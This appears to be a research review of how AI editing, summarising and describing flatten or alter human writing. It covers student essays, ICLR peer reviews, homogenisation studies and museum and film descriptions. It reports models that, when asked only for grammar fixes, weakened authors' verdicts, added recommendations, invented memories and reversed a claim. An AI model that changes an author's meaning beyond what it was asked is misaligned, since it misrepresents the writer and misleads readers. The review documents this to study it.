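The paper's most worrying claim is that models alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on what else the model receives. The researchers placed each essay on a map built from meaning embeddings and scored how far it moved. These are the scores for edits made without the expert's comments:

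| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| "Minimal" (rewrite at a similar length) | 0.347 | 0.240 |

With Gemini, the grammar edits moved the essays about a ninth as far as the rewrites did, and with GPT-5 mini about a fifth as far. Adding the expert's comments to the grammar prompt roughly tripled its effect, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. These scores come from a different embedding and aren't comparable with those above. The effect probably grew because the comments asked for changes to claims and evidence, which conflicted with the grammar task. Someone who asks only for grammar corrections should expect the smaller effect.

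### What happened to particular essays

Even when changes are small on average, some can be serious. One student began an essay by writing that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool", but that dying because the car made a mistake "is not", and ended it with a firm verdict. The table compares the student's own revision with three by GPT-5 mini.

| Version | Not having to pay attention | Verdict on self-driving cars |
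|---|---|---|
| First draft | "is cool" | "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" |
| Student's revision | "is cool" | Unchanged |
| Grammar | "sounds appealing" | "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" in the near term |
| "Minimal" | "sounds appealing" | "present serious trade-offs" |
| General | "might sound convenient" | Risks "outweigh the advantages" |

"Cool" is a choice of register, not a grammatical error, and the blunt "is not" depends on it for its effect. The grammar edit also weakened the verdict by adding "likely" and limiting it to the near term, and it added a recommendation to continue "cautious, well-regulated testing", which the student had not proposed. The "minimal" edit replaced the verdict with a balance of pros and cons.

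This is the same drift toward neutrality as in the money essays, and here the author's opinion is on record. But the general edit stayed firmly opposed to self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that the models pushed essays toward supporting the technology, but they rely on examples and embedding maps and don't report how many of the 86 essays changed sides.

Another student wrote about friends who crashed on a slippery road on their way to a birthday celebration, where the student was waiting. When told to expand the essay, GPT-5 mini added "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", but the student hadn't been on the trip. Its general edit made the road icy and blamed the crash partly on "impaired driving judgment", although the student had mentioned alcohol only as a general danger. It also cut the student's remark that driving is calming and enjoyable. In a memoir, invented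 memories like these would be worse than any loss of style.

Claude Haiku made a subtler mistake in a grammar edit. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps" America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku dropped "perhaps" and changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the conclusion.

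Writers may miss a change like that when the surrounding sentences have changed too. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested whether other models would catch it. Kaliutau took scientific passages on 80 topics, altered one claim in each, for instance by changing how certain or frequent something was, and asked four models whether the meaning was unchanged. The models wrongly approved the same altered sentence 23 to 60 percentage points more often when the rest of the passage had also been rewritten. A short checklist of claims to verify reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points. People comparing two drafts might do better than these models, but asking a second chatbot whether an edit is faithful is a poor safeguard unless the writer also specifies what to check.

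### Comparison with ordinary editing

Good editing can change a text a lot, so the students' revisions help to separate ordinary editing from what the models did. The students replaced few words but changed their arguments freely. The student with the crash story went from wariness to open opposition, adding a thesis, a paragraph about job losses, and a closing line against letting vehicles make decisions for people. The student who had written "cool" added a paragraph about hackers and deleted one about disabled passengers. Both left most of their original sentences unchanged.

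Copyeditors, by contrast, usually correct the sentences and leave the argument to the author. In these essays, GPT-5 mini reworded most of the sentences and also changed the arguments.

However, the students left errors in their own revisions, such as "I don' think" and "will no more be a problem". A competent copyeditor would have fixed both, so some of the models' additional changes were improvements. A human editor told to "rewrite" an essay would probably also have changed much more than its author did. The collection includes no professional edits, so it can't show how much further the models went than a copyeditor would. But a copyeditor who thought a verdict was too strong, or wanted more detail about a car crash, would have asked the author, whereas the models changed the verdict and made up the detail.

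On the embedding maps, students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models moved them further and in roughly the same direction, into a region that none of the human essays occupied. Moving in the same direction doesn't necessarily make essays more alike. In the money study, heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, which is some evidence of convergence. But the researchers drew that map with t-SNE, which shows which texts are neighbours better than how far apart they are, so the tightness of the cluster is weak evidence.

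### Reviews of scientific papers

The purpose of a peer review is to give a scientist's judgement of a colleague's paper, including its strengths, its weaknesses and whether to accept it. Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

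Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one review classed as entirely human and one classed as entirely AI-written. Each pair of reviews covered the same paper, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results. GPT-4o labelled up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review. The table converts the study's figures into the share of reviews that raised each point.

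| Point raised | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 12.0% | 4.1% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Practical application, as a strength | 6.1% | 10.3% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 10.7% | 18.2% |

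AI reviews commented much less on how well the papers were written, and more on whether their results would generalise to other settings. Some of the study's large percentages describe small differences. For example, AI reviews were reported to be 136% more likely to mention reproducibility, but this was a rise from 1.9% to 4.4%. The gap on clarity matters more, because people usually discover that a paper is unclear by getting lost in it, and a reviewer who has a model write the review may never read closely enough for that to happen.

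The difference in scores was small. Reviewers chose from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and AI reviews averaged 4.43 against 4.13 for human reviews. The gap of 0.30 equals the effect of about one reviewer in seven choosing the next grade up. The paper's abstract gives the gap as a full point, which its own results contradict. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a separate finding from Pangram's analysis, that AI reviews scored fully human-written papers about a point higher than fully AI-generated ones.

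It isn't clear whether these differences come from the models' judgement or from the reviewers who chose to use them. A detector can identify a model's wording, but not whether the reviewer supplied the opinions. Some reviewers may have given a model their notes to write up, and others may have uploaded the paper and submitted the result unchanged. Reviewers short of time may also have been more likely to use a model, and might have paid less attention to presentation even without one.

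Abdulhai and colleagues state that ICLR banned AI-generated reviews, and argue that reviewers therefore had good reason to be careful. But ICLR said its policy required reviewers to disclose any use of a model and take responsibility for what it wrote. Even so, researchers lose something when a review of their paper omits the complaint a human reader would have made.

### Summaries of other people's opinions

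Summaries raise the same problem for people who never chose to use a model, because somebody else can use one to condense their words. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries of Amazon product reviews and news interviews with the originals, and measured how often the framing changed between positive, neutral and negative. It changed in 14.5 to 16% of summaries by most of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama, and in 34.5% of those by Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model.

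All of these models are now old. A model's effect on tone seems to depend on the task. In the interviews, some neutral passages became negative and a similar share of negative ones became neutral. The models tended to play down customers' praise in the product reviews, but the models editing student essays added positive words.

When a summary combines many people's views, the unusual ones are the most likely to be lost. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on each of two public questions, and asked participants whether they thought their own view was a minority one. Models then summarised the opinions, and the researchers scored how well each summary represented each person. Every model tested represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. Any summariser has to leave something out of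 a short summary, and a view that hundreds of people share is easier to include.

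## Whether many writers using AI come to sound alike

Researchers have run experiments comparing people who wrote with and without a model to see whether writers become more alike, rather than merely shift in the same direction. They have also looked for changes in published writing since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The experiments are better evidence of cause, but most measure whether people's ideas become alike, which is only part of sounding alike.

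### Early experiments

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, ran one of the first controlled tests. They hired 38 freelance writers to produce essays of about 300 words on questions such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT (a related model tuned on human feedback). When using a model, the writer could press the tab key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. This gave 100 essays of each kind, spread over ten topics.

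Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from either model, and the models supplied about a third of the characters in the finished essays. To compare content, Padmakumar and He used another model to reduce each essay to a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of each list overlapped with that of lists from other essays on the same topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 for those written with GPT-3 and 0.166 for those written with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was significant.

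The difference between the two models matters more than the size of the rise. The same people used the same interface and took about as much text from each model, so the most likely cause is InstructGPT's tuning. InstructGPT's five suggestions overlapped nearly twice as much as GPT-3's did (0.20 against 0.11). The phrase "keep up with the news" appeared 14 times in the InstructGPT essays and 6 times in the unaided ones. The parts people typed themselves were no more repetitive than usual. In this experiment, the sameness came from suggested text that writers accepted, so accepting less of it would have reduced the effect. Padmakumar and He warn that people might start to write differently after longer use.

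Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested what happens when people take only ideas from a model. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group had no help, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

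| Change compared with unaided stories | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, as rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (suits its audience, could become a publishable book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the rest of the group's stories, out of 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a creativity test. With up to five AI ideas, their stories were rated 10.7% higher for novelty and as much as 26.6% higher for how well written they were, while the most creative people gained almost nothing. Similarity scores rose by less than one point, but the unaided stories' scores covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. This comparison is rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

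Each story in a collection can improve while the collection becomes less varied, because variety depends on how the stories differ from one another. Suppose three people working alone would write about a mutiny, a whale and a stowaway, and readers would score the stories 4, 5 and 6 out of 9. A model then suggests a hidden map to all three, and each story about the map scores 7. Every writer has done better, and anyone who reads just one story gets a better one, but an anthology of all three would be repetitive. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma: each writer has a reason to keep using the model, even though readers as a group have less to choose from.

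Offering writers more ideas did little to reduce the similarity. Those in the third group asked for 2.55 ideas on average, yet their stories were nearly as similar as those of people who could have only one. But all of these writers had to type their own sentences, and the researchers compared the stories using meaning embeddings, which register style poorly. The result is therefore good evidence that the writers' plots converged, but little evidence about whether their voices did.

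### The pooled estimate

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working without it. Because some studies supplied several measurements of the same participants, de Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level analysis, which allows for the resemblance between results from one study. They found a small but significant increase in similarity, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to prefer positive results) did not explain it.

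*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect of d = 0.334. Here d compares scores for similarity or variety, so it measures convergence. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI would be more typical of its group than a random unaided piece about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

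Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect in the analysis was strongest for generating ideas for a defined problem, such as better public transport. There were no clear differences among the other three kinds of task, which were open-ended thinking (such as listing uses for a paperclip), writing, and visual art. This is probably because a defined problem has fewer plausible answers, and a model gives everyone the same obvious ones. The pooled figure may therefore be somewhat too high for stories or essays.

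A few of the studies gave people a new task after they had stopped using the model, and their ideas still tended to be more alike. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer consider this finding preliminary. If it is confirmed, accepting fewer suggestions would not fully solve the problem. The analysis defines homogenisation as a loss of diversity in meaning, so it does not address whether writers' styles converge.

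### The spread of styles in published writing

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much writing styles varied. The study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts in seven collections. About 778,000 of them come from three collections: stories on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, local news from the American site Patch, and computer-science abstracts. The stories and abstracts run from January 2018 to November 2024, and the news stops a year earlier.

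Sourati and colleagues scored every text on five features of what they call writing complexity. Four describe vocabulary, such as the share of words that appear only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month they calculated the variance of each feature, which is the square of the standard deviation, and averaged the five results. They then fitted this equation to each collection:

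variance = a + b₁ · Time + b₂ · Onset + b₃ · Post

Time counts from the start of the data, Onset changes from 0 to 1 when ChatGPT comes out, and Post counts the time since then. b₁ is the trend before the release, b₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

| Collection | Trend before ChatGPT | Jump at release | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling |
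| Local news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Falling |
| Computer-science abstracts | Already falling | None detected | Falling more than twice as fast |

In all three collections, texts became more uniform over time after ChatGPT's release. The sudden drop in variation in local news is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because thousands of contributors would have had to start using it almost immediately. The later trend in local news was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

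To link the trend to AI use, Sourati and colleagues estimated the share of AI-written texts each month with a detector called Binoculars. They then ran a Granger test to check whether past AI use helped predict the variance of the texts better than past variance alone. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for local news.

The Reddit result is fragile. The test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate 41 quantities from 62 months of data. ChatGPT didn't exist for 59 of the 83 months in the full series. The detector would have had very little AI text to find in those months, so most of the variation in its readings was probably error. Even a solid Granger result would show only that changes in one series tend to come before changes in the other.

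### Spread under rewriting

An experiment in the same paper gets closer to the cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all long since replaced. These are the changes in variance for two of the twelve prompts, calculated from the paper's rounded figures:

| Model and prompt | Abstracts | Reddit stories |
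|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, grammar | +23% | −24% |

Rewriting usually reduces variance, but not always. The paper's abstract and the press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both give the fall as 21 to 50%. That range covers most of these results, but it omits a smaller significant fall and the one case where variance rose. That rise was significant in one of the two statistical tests.

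Variance also makes the change look larger than a reader would find it, because it squares the distances from the average. A 21 to 50% fall in variance is a fall of about 11 to 29% in standard deviation. Some of this fall could also come from changes in story length. The share of distinct words in a text falls as the text gets longer, so if a model made stories more equal in length, their vocabulary would look more uniform.

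### Clues to the author

The other four collections come from people whose traits researchers already knew. Speeches by 710 members of the US Congress are labeled with the speakers' age, gender and party, and essays and Facebook posts are labeled with their writers' scores on psychological questionnaires. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess these traits from the original texts, then ran the programs on rewritten versions. The scores below are F1, which measures accuracy from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. The last column is calculated from the others.

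| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

Rewriting with AI removed between a third and a half of the programs' advantage over guessing for most of the writers' traits, and nearly all of it for age. Sourati and colleagues describe the average loss as about six percentage points, which understates the effect because the programs were never far above guessing. Some people would welcome this loss, since the same clues let an employer or a government profile a writer without asking.

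After rewriting, the programs more often misclassified authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. This suggests that some of the loss in accuracy came from a shift in the writing, not from writers sounding more alike. Tests using programs trained only on the originals can't separate these two effects. Training new programs on the rewritten texts would show how much information about the author was left.

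Sourati and colleagues also checked whether known psychological links between words and traits held in the rewrites. Some weakened a lot. Women in Congress used more negative-emotion words than men, but the difference fell from a d of 0.25 in the original speeches to 0.09 in the rewrites. The link between religious words and a concern for purity remained intact. The paper's count of lost links exaggerates the damage because it includes some that hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, but was no longer statistically significant.

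### Whether the meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues conclude that models keep the content of a text while flattening its style. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewrite had a meaning similarity above 0.95. But Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the verdicts in students' essays. Both findings can be right, because the studies used different texts, instructions and measures.

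The students were arguing for an opinion, and adding "likely" to an opinion changes it, whereas a story can lose a word like that and keep the same plot. The instructions in the essay study were also more likely to change the meaning. Some were to expand the text or act on an expert's criticisms, while Sourati's were to polish it, and four of the twelve specified that the meaning or content should stay the same.

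The biggest difference is probably in the measures, since meaning embeddings can give high similarity scores to texts with different ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used OpenAI embeddings, unaided stories scored about 0.83 on average against an AI idea that their writers had never seen. Texts on one topic therefore use only a small part of the scale, and two of them could score 0.95 or higher while reaching different verdicts.

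Sourati and colleagues supported the scores by having four co-authors compare 20 Reddit stories with their rewrites. Their ratings averaged 2.97 out of 3, but a 3 allowed for minor differences in information, and none of the 20 was an argument. One of the paper's examples shows what such a check can miss. A captive strapped to a chair struggles and finds that "I could still rotate my torso". Asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained." The rewrite keeps the straps, the chair and the limited movement but loses the first-person narrator.

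### News in 34 languages and 44 years of conference papers

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the effect in a much larger body of published text. He took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, cut them in half, had GPT-4.1-mini finish them, and compared the model's endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

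Juzek next tracked how often real news used the 20 words that the model most overused in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while a comparison set of words that the model and journalists had used equally became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and fell in 8. The change varied widely between languages, with increases of 88.9% in Romanian and 70.8% in German.

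These figures are good evidence that news writing has moved toward the models' vocabulary, but they don't show that journalists now write more alike. A rare word can make texts differ more as it spreads. If the share of articles containing "emphasize" grows from 1% to 10%, the chance that only one of two random articles contains it rises from about 2% to 18%. That chance falls only once more than half of all articles use the word. Juzek notes that an earlier study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues also found an increase in the models' vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

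Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Papers for the 2024 conference, submitted in September 2023, were the first whose authors could have written with ChatGPT or its rivals. Papers from 2024–2026 had longer words and were harder to read than those from the previous three years, but a length-adjusted measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9%. They take the rise as evidence against homogenisation.

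That measure only describes the variety of words within each paper, and a thousand papers could all have the same rich vocabulary. Something like this seems to have happened in Sourati and colleagues' abstracts, which became more complex on average but varied less in complexity. Kosch and colleagues' better test counts the four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper, using 25 papers from each year cut to the same length. An average of 0.39% of phrases were shared from 2009 to 2020. The figure was between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three conferences before authors could have used ChatGPT, and it ended when use was probably at its highest.

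So shared phrases at CHI do not follow the spread of AI. Writers might still share sentence patterns or opinions that this count can't detect. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose that models make wording more varied while making ideas more alike. They tested this on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT. If they are right, a growing vocabulary would not be evidence that people's ideas remain varied.

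Some words common in AI writing also rose and fell quickly in CHI papers. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Authors may have started deleting "delve" after it became a joke, or newer models may have stopped using it.

### Other explanations for the trends

Every study that compares writing before and after ChatGPT has to account for other changes over the same years, including some unrelated to writing. In an early version of their phrase count, Kosch and colleagues saw phrase sharing decline over the latest conferences. The cause was the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled from 2020 but in only 6% of papers the year before. CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, just as words began to get longer.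 Papers of every length changed by about the same amount, so paper length wasn't responsible, but the new format could have had other effects.

The mix of writers also changed. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, and many of the newcomers may have had different writing habits. On a site like Reddit, the range of styles would shrink if the most unusual contributors left, even if everyone who stayed wrote as before. Neither Kosch nor Sourati and their colleagues followed the same authors through the period. Tracking the same people, and comparing those who started using a model with those who didn't, would separate changes in how people write from changes in who is writing.

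A change in topics is easier to rule out as the explanation. Many computing papers are now about language models, so they share vocabulary regardless of who writes them. Kosch and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could tell papers from before and after 2024 by their function words alone, since these carry almost no subject matter. The program scored 0.864, where 0.5 is chance. The same test on papers from before and after 2014 scored 0.581. The way CHI authors write did change, though this test doesn't identify the cause.

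Older software may have started some of these trends. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained programs to identify authors' native languages from traces in their scientific English. The programs' accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points over the period studied. Most of that drop came around 2016, when machine translation improved sharply and language models were not yet widely used. The further drop after language models arrived was smaller and not statistically significant. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the papers, however, the traces weakened more than they had between periods, even in recent papers where they were already faint.

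## How models describe art, photographs and film

A model's description of a picture can carry a voice even though there is no writer's draft to flatten, because the describer chooses what to mention, in what order and in how much detail. Many people who rely on descriptions are blind or have low vision. Museums and websites provide alt text, which is a short description that screen-reading software speaks aloud, and sometimes a longer visual description. Films and television programmes may have audio description, a narration that fits between lines of dialogue.

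Two large American museums now use AI to describe almost every artwork pictured on their websites. Both have written guides that tell describers to leave out their own interpretations. If one of their AI descriptions sounds impersonal, the cause may be the model, the museum's instructions, or both.

### Cleveland's system, step by step

In the Cleveland Museum of Art's *Making Art Accessible to All*, staff explain how they produced descriptions for the main images of more than 68,000 objects:

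1. In summer 2023 the museum began work on a style guide with Prime Access Consulting, an accessibility firm led by disabled experts. The guide sets out how to organise a description, which details matter most and what language is acceptable.
2. Staff wrote descriptions of the collection's highlights and a range of other objects by hand, and revised them after comments from the firm.
3. The museum paused the project for more than a year because the available models couldn't follow the guide. In 2025 it resumed with help from Google Arts & Culture, using Google's model Gemini. Staff spent months refining prompts that combined the guide's rules with hand-written descriptions as examples.
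4. A program scores how closely each new description matches its image. Descriptions that reach a set threshold go straight online, and the program flags the rest for human review.

The descriptions went live in spring 2026, according to the Cleveland Museum of Art's *AI in Service of Art, Learning, and Accessibility*. Each is attached to one image rather than to the artwork, because a description of a statue's front would be wrong for a photograph of its back. The museum labels the AI descriptions, and its databases let staff replace them with human writing but don't let AI descriptions replace human ones.

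The guide says descriptions can be up to 75 words long, must use complete sentences that a general audience can follow, and must cover only what the image shows. The examples in the prompt show Gemini how to write, but in the museum's house style, which several people had already adjusted to one set of rules. Even a perfect imitation would sound like the museum rather than any particular member of staff.

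### What the automatic check can catch

The museum's score is a cosine similarity, the measure that researchers also use to compare two texts. Comparing a text with a picture requires an embedding model that has learned from images paired with captions, so that it converts a picture and a fitting description into similar lists of numbers. Monet's *Woman with a Parasol*, which shows a woman and a boy on a grassy hill, can illustrate what such a check is likely to do with four invented descriptions:

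| Description | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A knight in armour rides a white horse through a forest. | Fails, because it describes a different picture |
| A woman with a green parasol stands on a grassy hill with her back to us. | Probably passes, although she is looking at us |
| A woman with a green parasol stands on a grassy hill, with a boy behind her. | Passes |
| A boy stands waist-deep in grass, apart from a woman whose parasol almost touches the top of the picture. | Passes |

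The check should catch a description that is attached to the wrong image or mostly invented. It is less likely to catch one false detail in a description that otherwise matches the image. It also doesn't measure perspective. The last two descriptions are both accurate, but one is about a woman and the other is about a boy's distance from her, and a score for how well each fits the picture is no basis for preferring either.

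The program also does not compare descriptions with one another, so all 68,000 could begin the same way, pick out the same kinds of detail, and still pass. Detecting this sameness would require measuring variety across the whole collection.

A more capable model could grade the writing, but its explanations might not help much. *How well can VLMs rate audio descriptions* (2026) tested this on 10 videos, each with one description by a person and three by models. The ratings models gave were close to those of experts, but the models' explanations were less reliable than people's and less useful for making improvements.

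### The National Gallery of Art's descriptions

The National Gallery of Art in Washington has used AI on a larger scale. In December 2025, *How to describe a work of art* (Cieslik, 2025) reported that the gallery had put hundreds of short descriptions online, written by contractors and volunteers. In 2026 the gallery extended automated descriptions to more than 140,000 works, according to Fakewhale's *The National Gallery of Art in Washington Uses AI to Automate Artwork*, a commentary on the gallery's announcement. The programme of MCN (2026), a conference for museum technologists, confirms the project but not that figure. It lists a joint talk by staff of the two museums on how they used generative AI to describe every primary image in their collections.

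| | Cleveland | National Gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than 68,000 objects, some described by hand | More than 140,000 automated descriptions |
| Length in the style guide | Up to 75 words | About 100 to 300 words, for human writers |
| Staff review | Before publication, for descriptions with low scores | After publication, starting with the most-viewed images |
| Label on AI text | Yes | Yes |

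Reviewers at the two museums are likely to miss different mistakes. Cleveland's reviewers may never see a plausible error in the description of a famous painting if that description scores well. The National Gallery's reviewers should reach that painting early, but may take years to reach an obscure print. Fakewhale argues that this order favours artists who are already well known, because teachers and researchers will find the pages about those artists more reliable and visit them more.

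In *Supporting AI Literacy & Policy at the National Gallery of Art*, Stein (2026) told other museum professionals in April that the gallery's AI policy allowed no unsupervised use. The gallery's practice of publishing descriptions before staff have reviewed them fits that policy only if supervising the system as a whole counts as supervision.

### What the rule removes and what the model removes

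Much of the missing subjectivity is deliberate. Cleveland's guide says that descriptions should not interpret an artwork's emotion or meaning, or add outside context, so that visitors can "make interpretations on their own terms". The rule applies to both staff and Gemini, so neither should call a portrait lonely. Curators add interpretation elsewhere on the page.

The National Gallery of Art's *Collection Image Descriptions*, a guide for human writers, likewise tells them not to rely on their own knowledge or interpretation of a work. It also tells them not to name the people in a picture unless a name would help the listener follow the description. The gallery's description of *Woman with a Parasol* therefore doesn't identify the woman as Madame Monet, although the painting's full title does.

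Writers still have many choices within these rules. That description, which a person wrote, begins "From low on a hillside, we look up", establishing the viewer's position before describing anyone's clothes. Later it notes that strokes of white paint "suggest a veil fluttering in the breeze". It doesn't say whether the woman is happy, but it has a physical viewpoint and a feeling for how the paint works. The guide encourages this by telling writers to choose their own path around a picture, compare things to familiar objects and say when a detail is ambiguous.

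Length limits also reduce that freedom. The Monet description is about 250 words long, more than three times Cleveland's limit of 75. Its first 75 words end partway through the description of the woman's dress, before the veil. A writer who knew the limit would choose different details, but would still have room for fewer of them.

Models can also add interpretation. Fakewhale discusses the gallery's automated description of *Untitled (Abstract)* by Mavis Pusey. The description begins with black geometric shapes and white space, then compares them to a city seen from an unusual angle or to puzzle pieces. A listener could easily think Pusey had painted a city. The comparison may still be within the gallery's rules, since its guide lets human writers use comparisons to bring a detail to life. One example can't show whether the model often makes such comparisons. If cityscapes and puzzle pieces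 recurred in descriptions of unrelated abstract works, the pattern would resemble most models' choice of a river as a metaphor for time.

Leaving out context can also prevent errors. Monk (2026), in *What a model sees with nothing to go on*, had a small model describe 5,228 objects from the Museo Egizio, an Egyptian museum in Turin, using only their photographs. An earlier version of his system also gave the model each object's title. When the title was *Medal to Commemorate the Treaty of Versailles*, the model reported those words as an inscription on the medal. Removing titles solved the problem. The National Gallery trusts human writers to know a painting's title and describe only what they see, but this model confused the title with what was in the photograph.

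Researchers could isolate the model's effect by comparing human and AI descriptions of the same objects, written under the same guide. Cleveland is well placed to do this because its databases record which descriptions are human and which are AI-generated. Its account of the project shows one example of each but doesn't compare them systematically.

### Film and television

Research on film comes closer to that comparison, because a person and a model can describe the same scene in the same gap between lines of dialogue. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) used five films that professionals had already described in German and Italian. They generated two more versions, one with GPT-4o and one with two small open models from the Qwen family. Each system first described the shots in detail in English, then condensed that description into German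 or Italian to fit the gap, following guidelines for audio description in that language.

One professional describer per language then rated the descriptions and marked errors without knowing which ones humans had written. "Vague words" in the table are the equivalents of words like "someone" and "thing".

| | Human | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per description, German | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
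| Errors per description, Italian | 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Average rating out of 5, German | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Average rating out of 5, Italian | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Vague words per 100, German | 0.67 | 2.85 | 6.68 |
| Vague words per 100, Italian | 0.28 | 2.14 | 4.30 |

The human descriptions were better on every measure in the table. Their few errors were mostly in grammar or fluency, while the models misidentified characters and described things that hadn't happened. Those mistakes lowered the ratings most, and they can leave a blind viewer unable to follow the plot.

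The vague wording is a loss, and no rule required it. GPT-4o used vague words about four times as often as the human describers in German and nearly eight times as often in Italian. Some of this vagueness probably came from poor recognition rather than a habit of style, since a system that can't identify a character has to write "someone". A model that recognises faces better might be less vague without having a more distinctive voice.

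The Italian results include a clearer sign of a default style. Italian speakers usually leave out a subject pronoun when the verb makes it clear. The human describers left out 92% of such pronouns, while GPT-4o left out 80%. The Italian expert also marked some of the models' phrasing as English wording carried over into Italian. The English first step may be partly responsible. Because the study used only one expert per language, it is unclear whether the models were worse at Italian than at German or the Italian expert was stricter. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

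Models also make mistakes when describing factual television, which should be easier because it has less plot to follow. In a test commissioned by the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, University of Surrey researchers compared three models with professional describers on more than 160 short segments from BBC series, including *Gardeners' World* and *Bargain Hunt*. RNIB's summary, *Exploring AI-generated audio description* (2025), reports that the models wrote more fluently than expected but often misidentified people and referred vaguely to objects. They also sometimes gave more visual detail than the professionals did, which made their descriptions too long for the gaps in speech.

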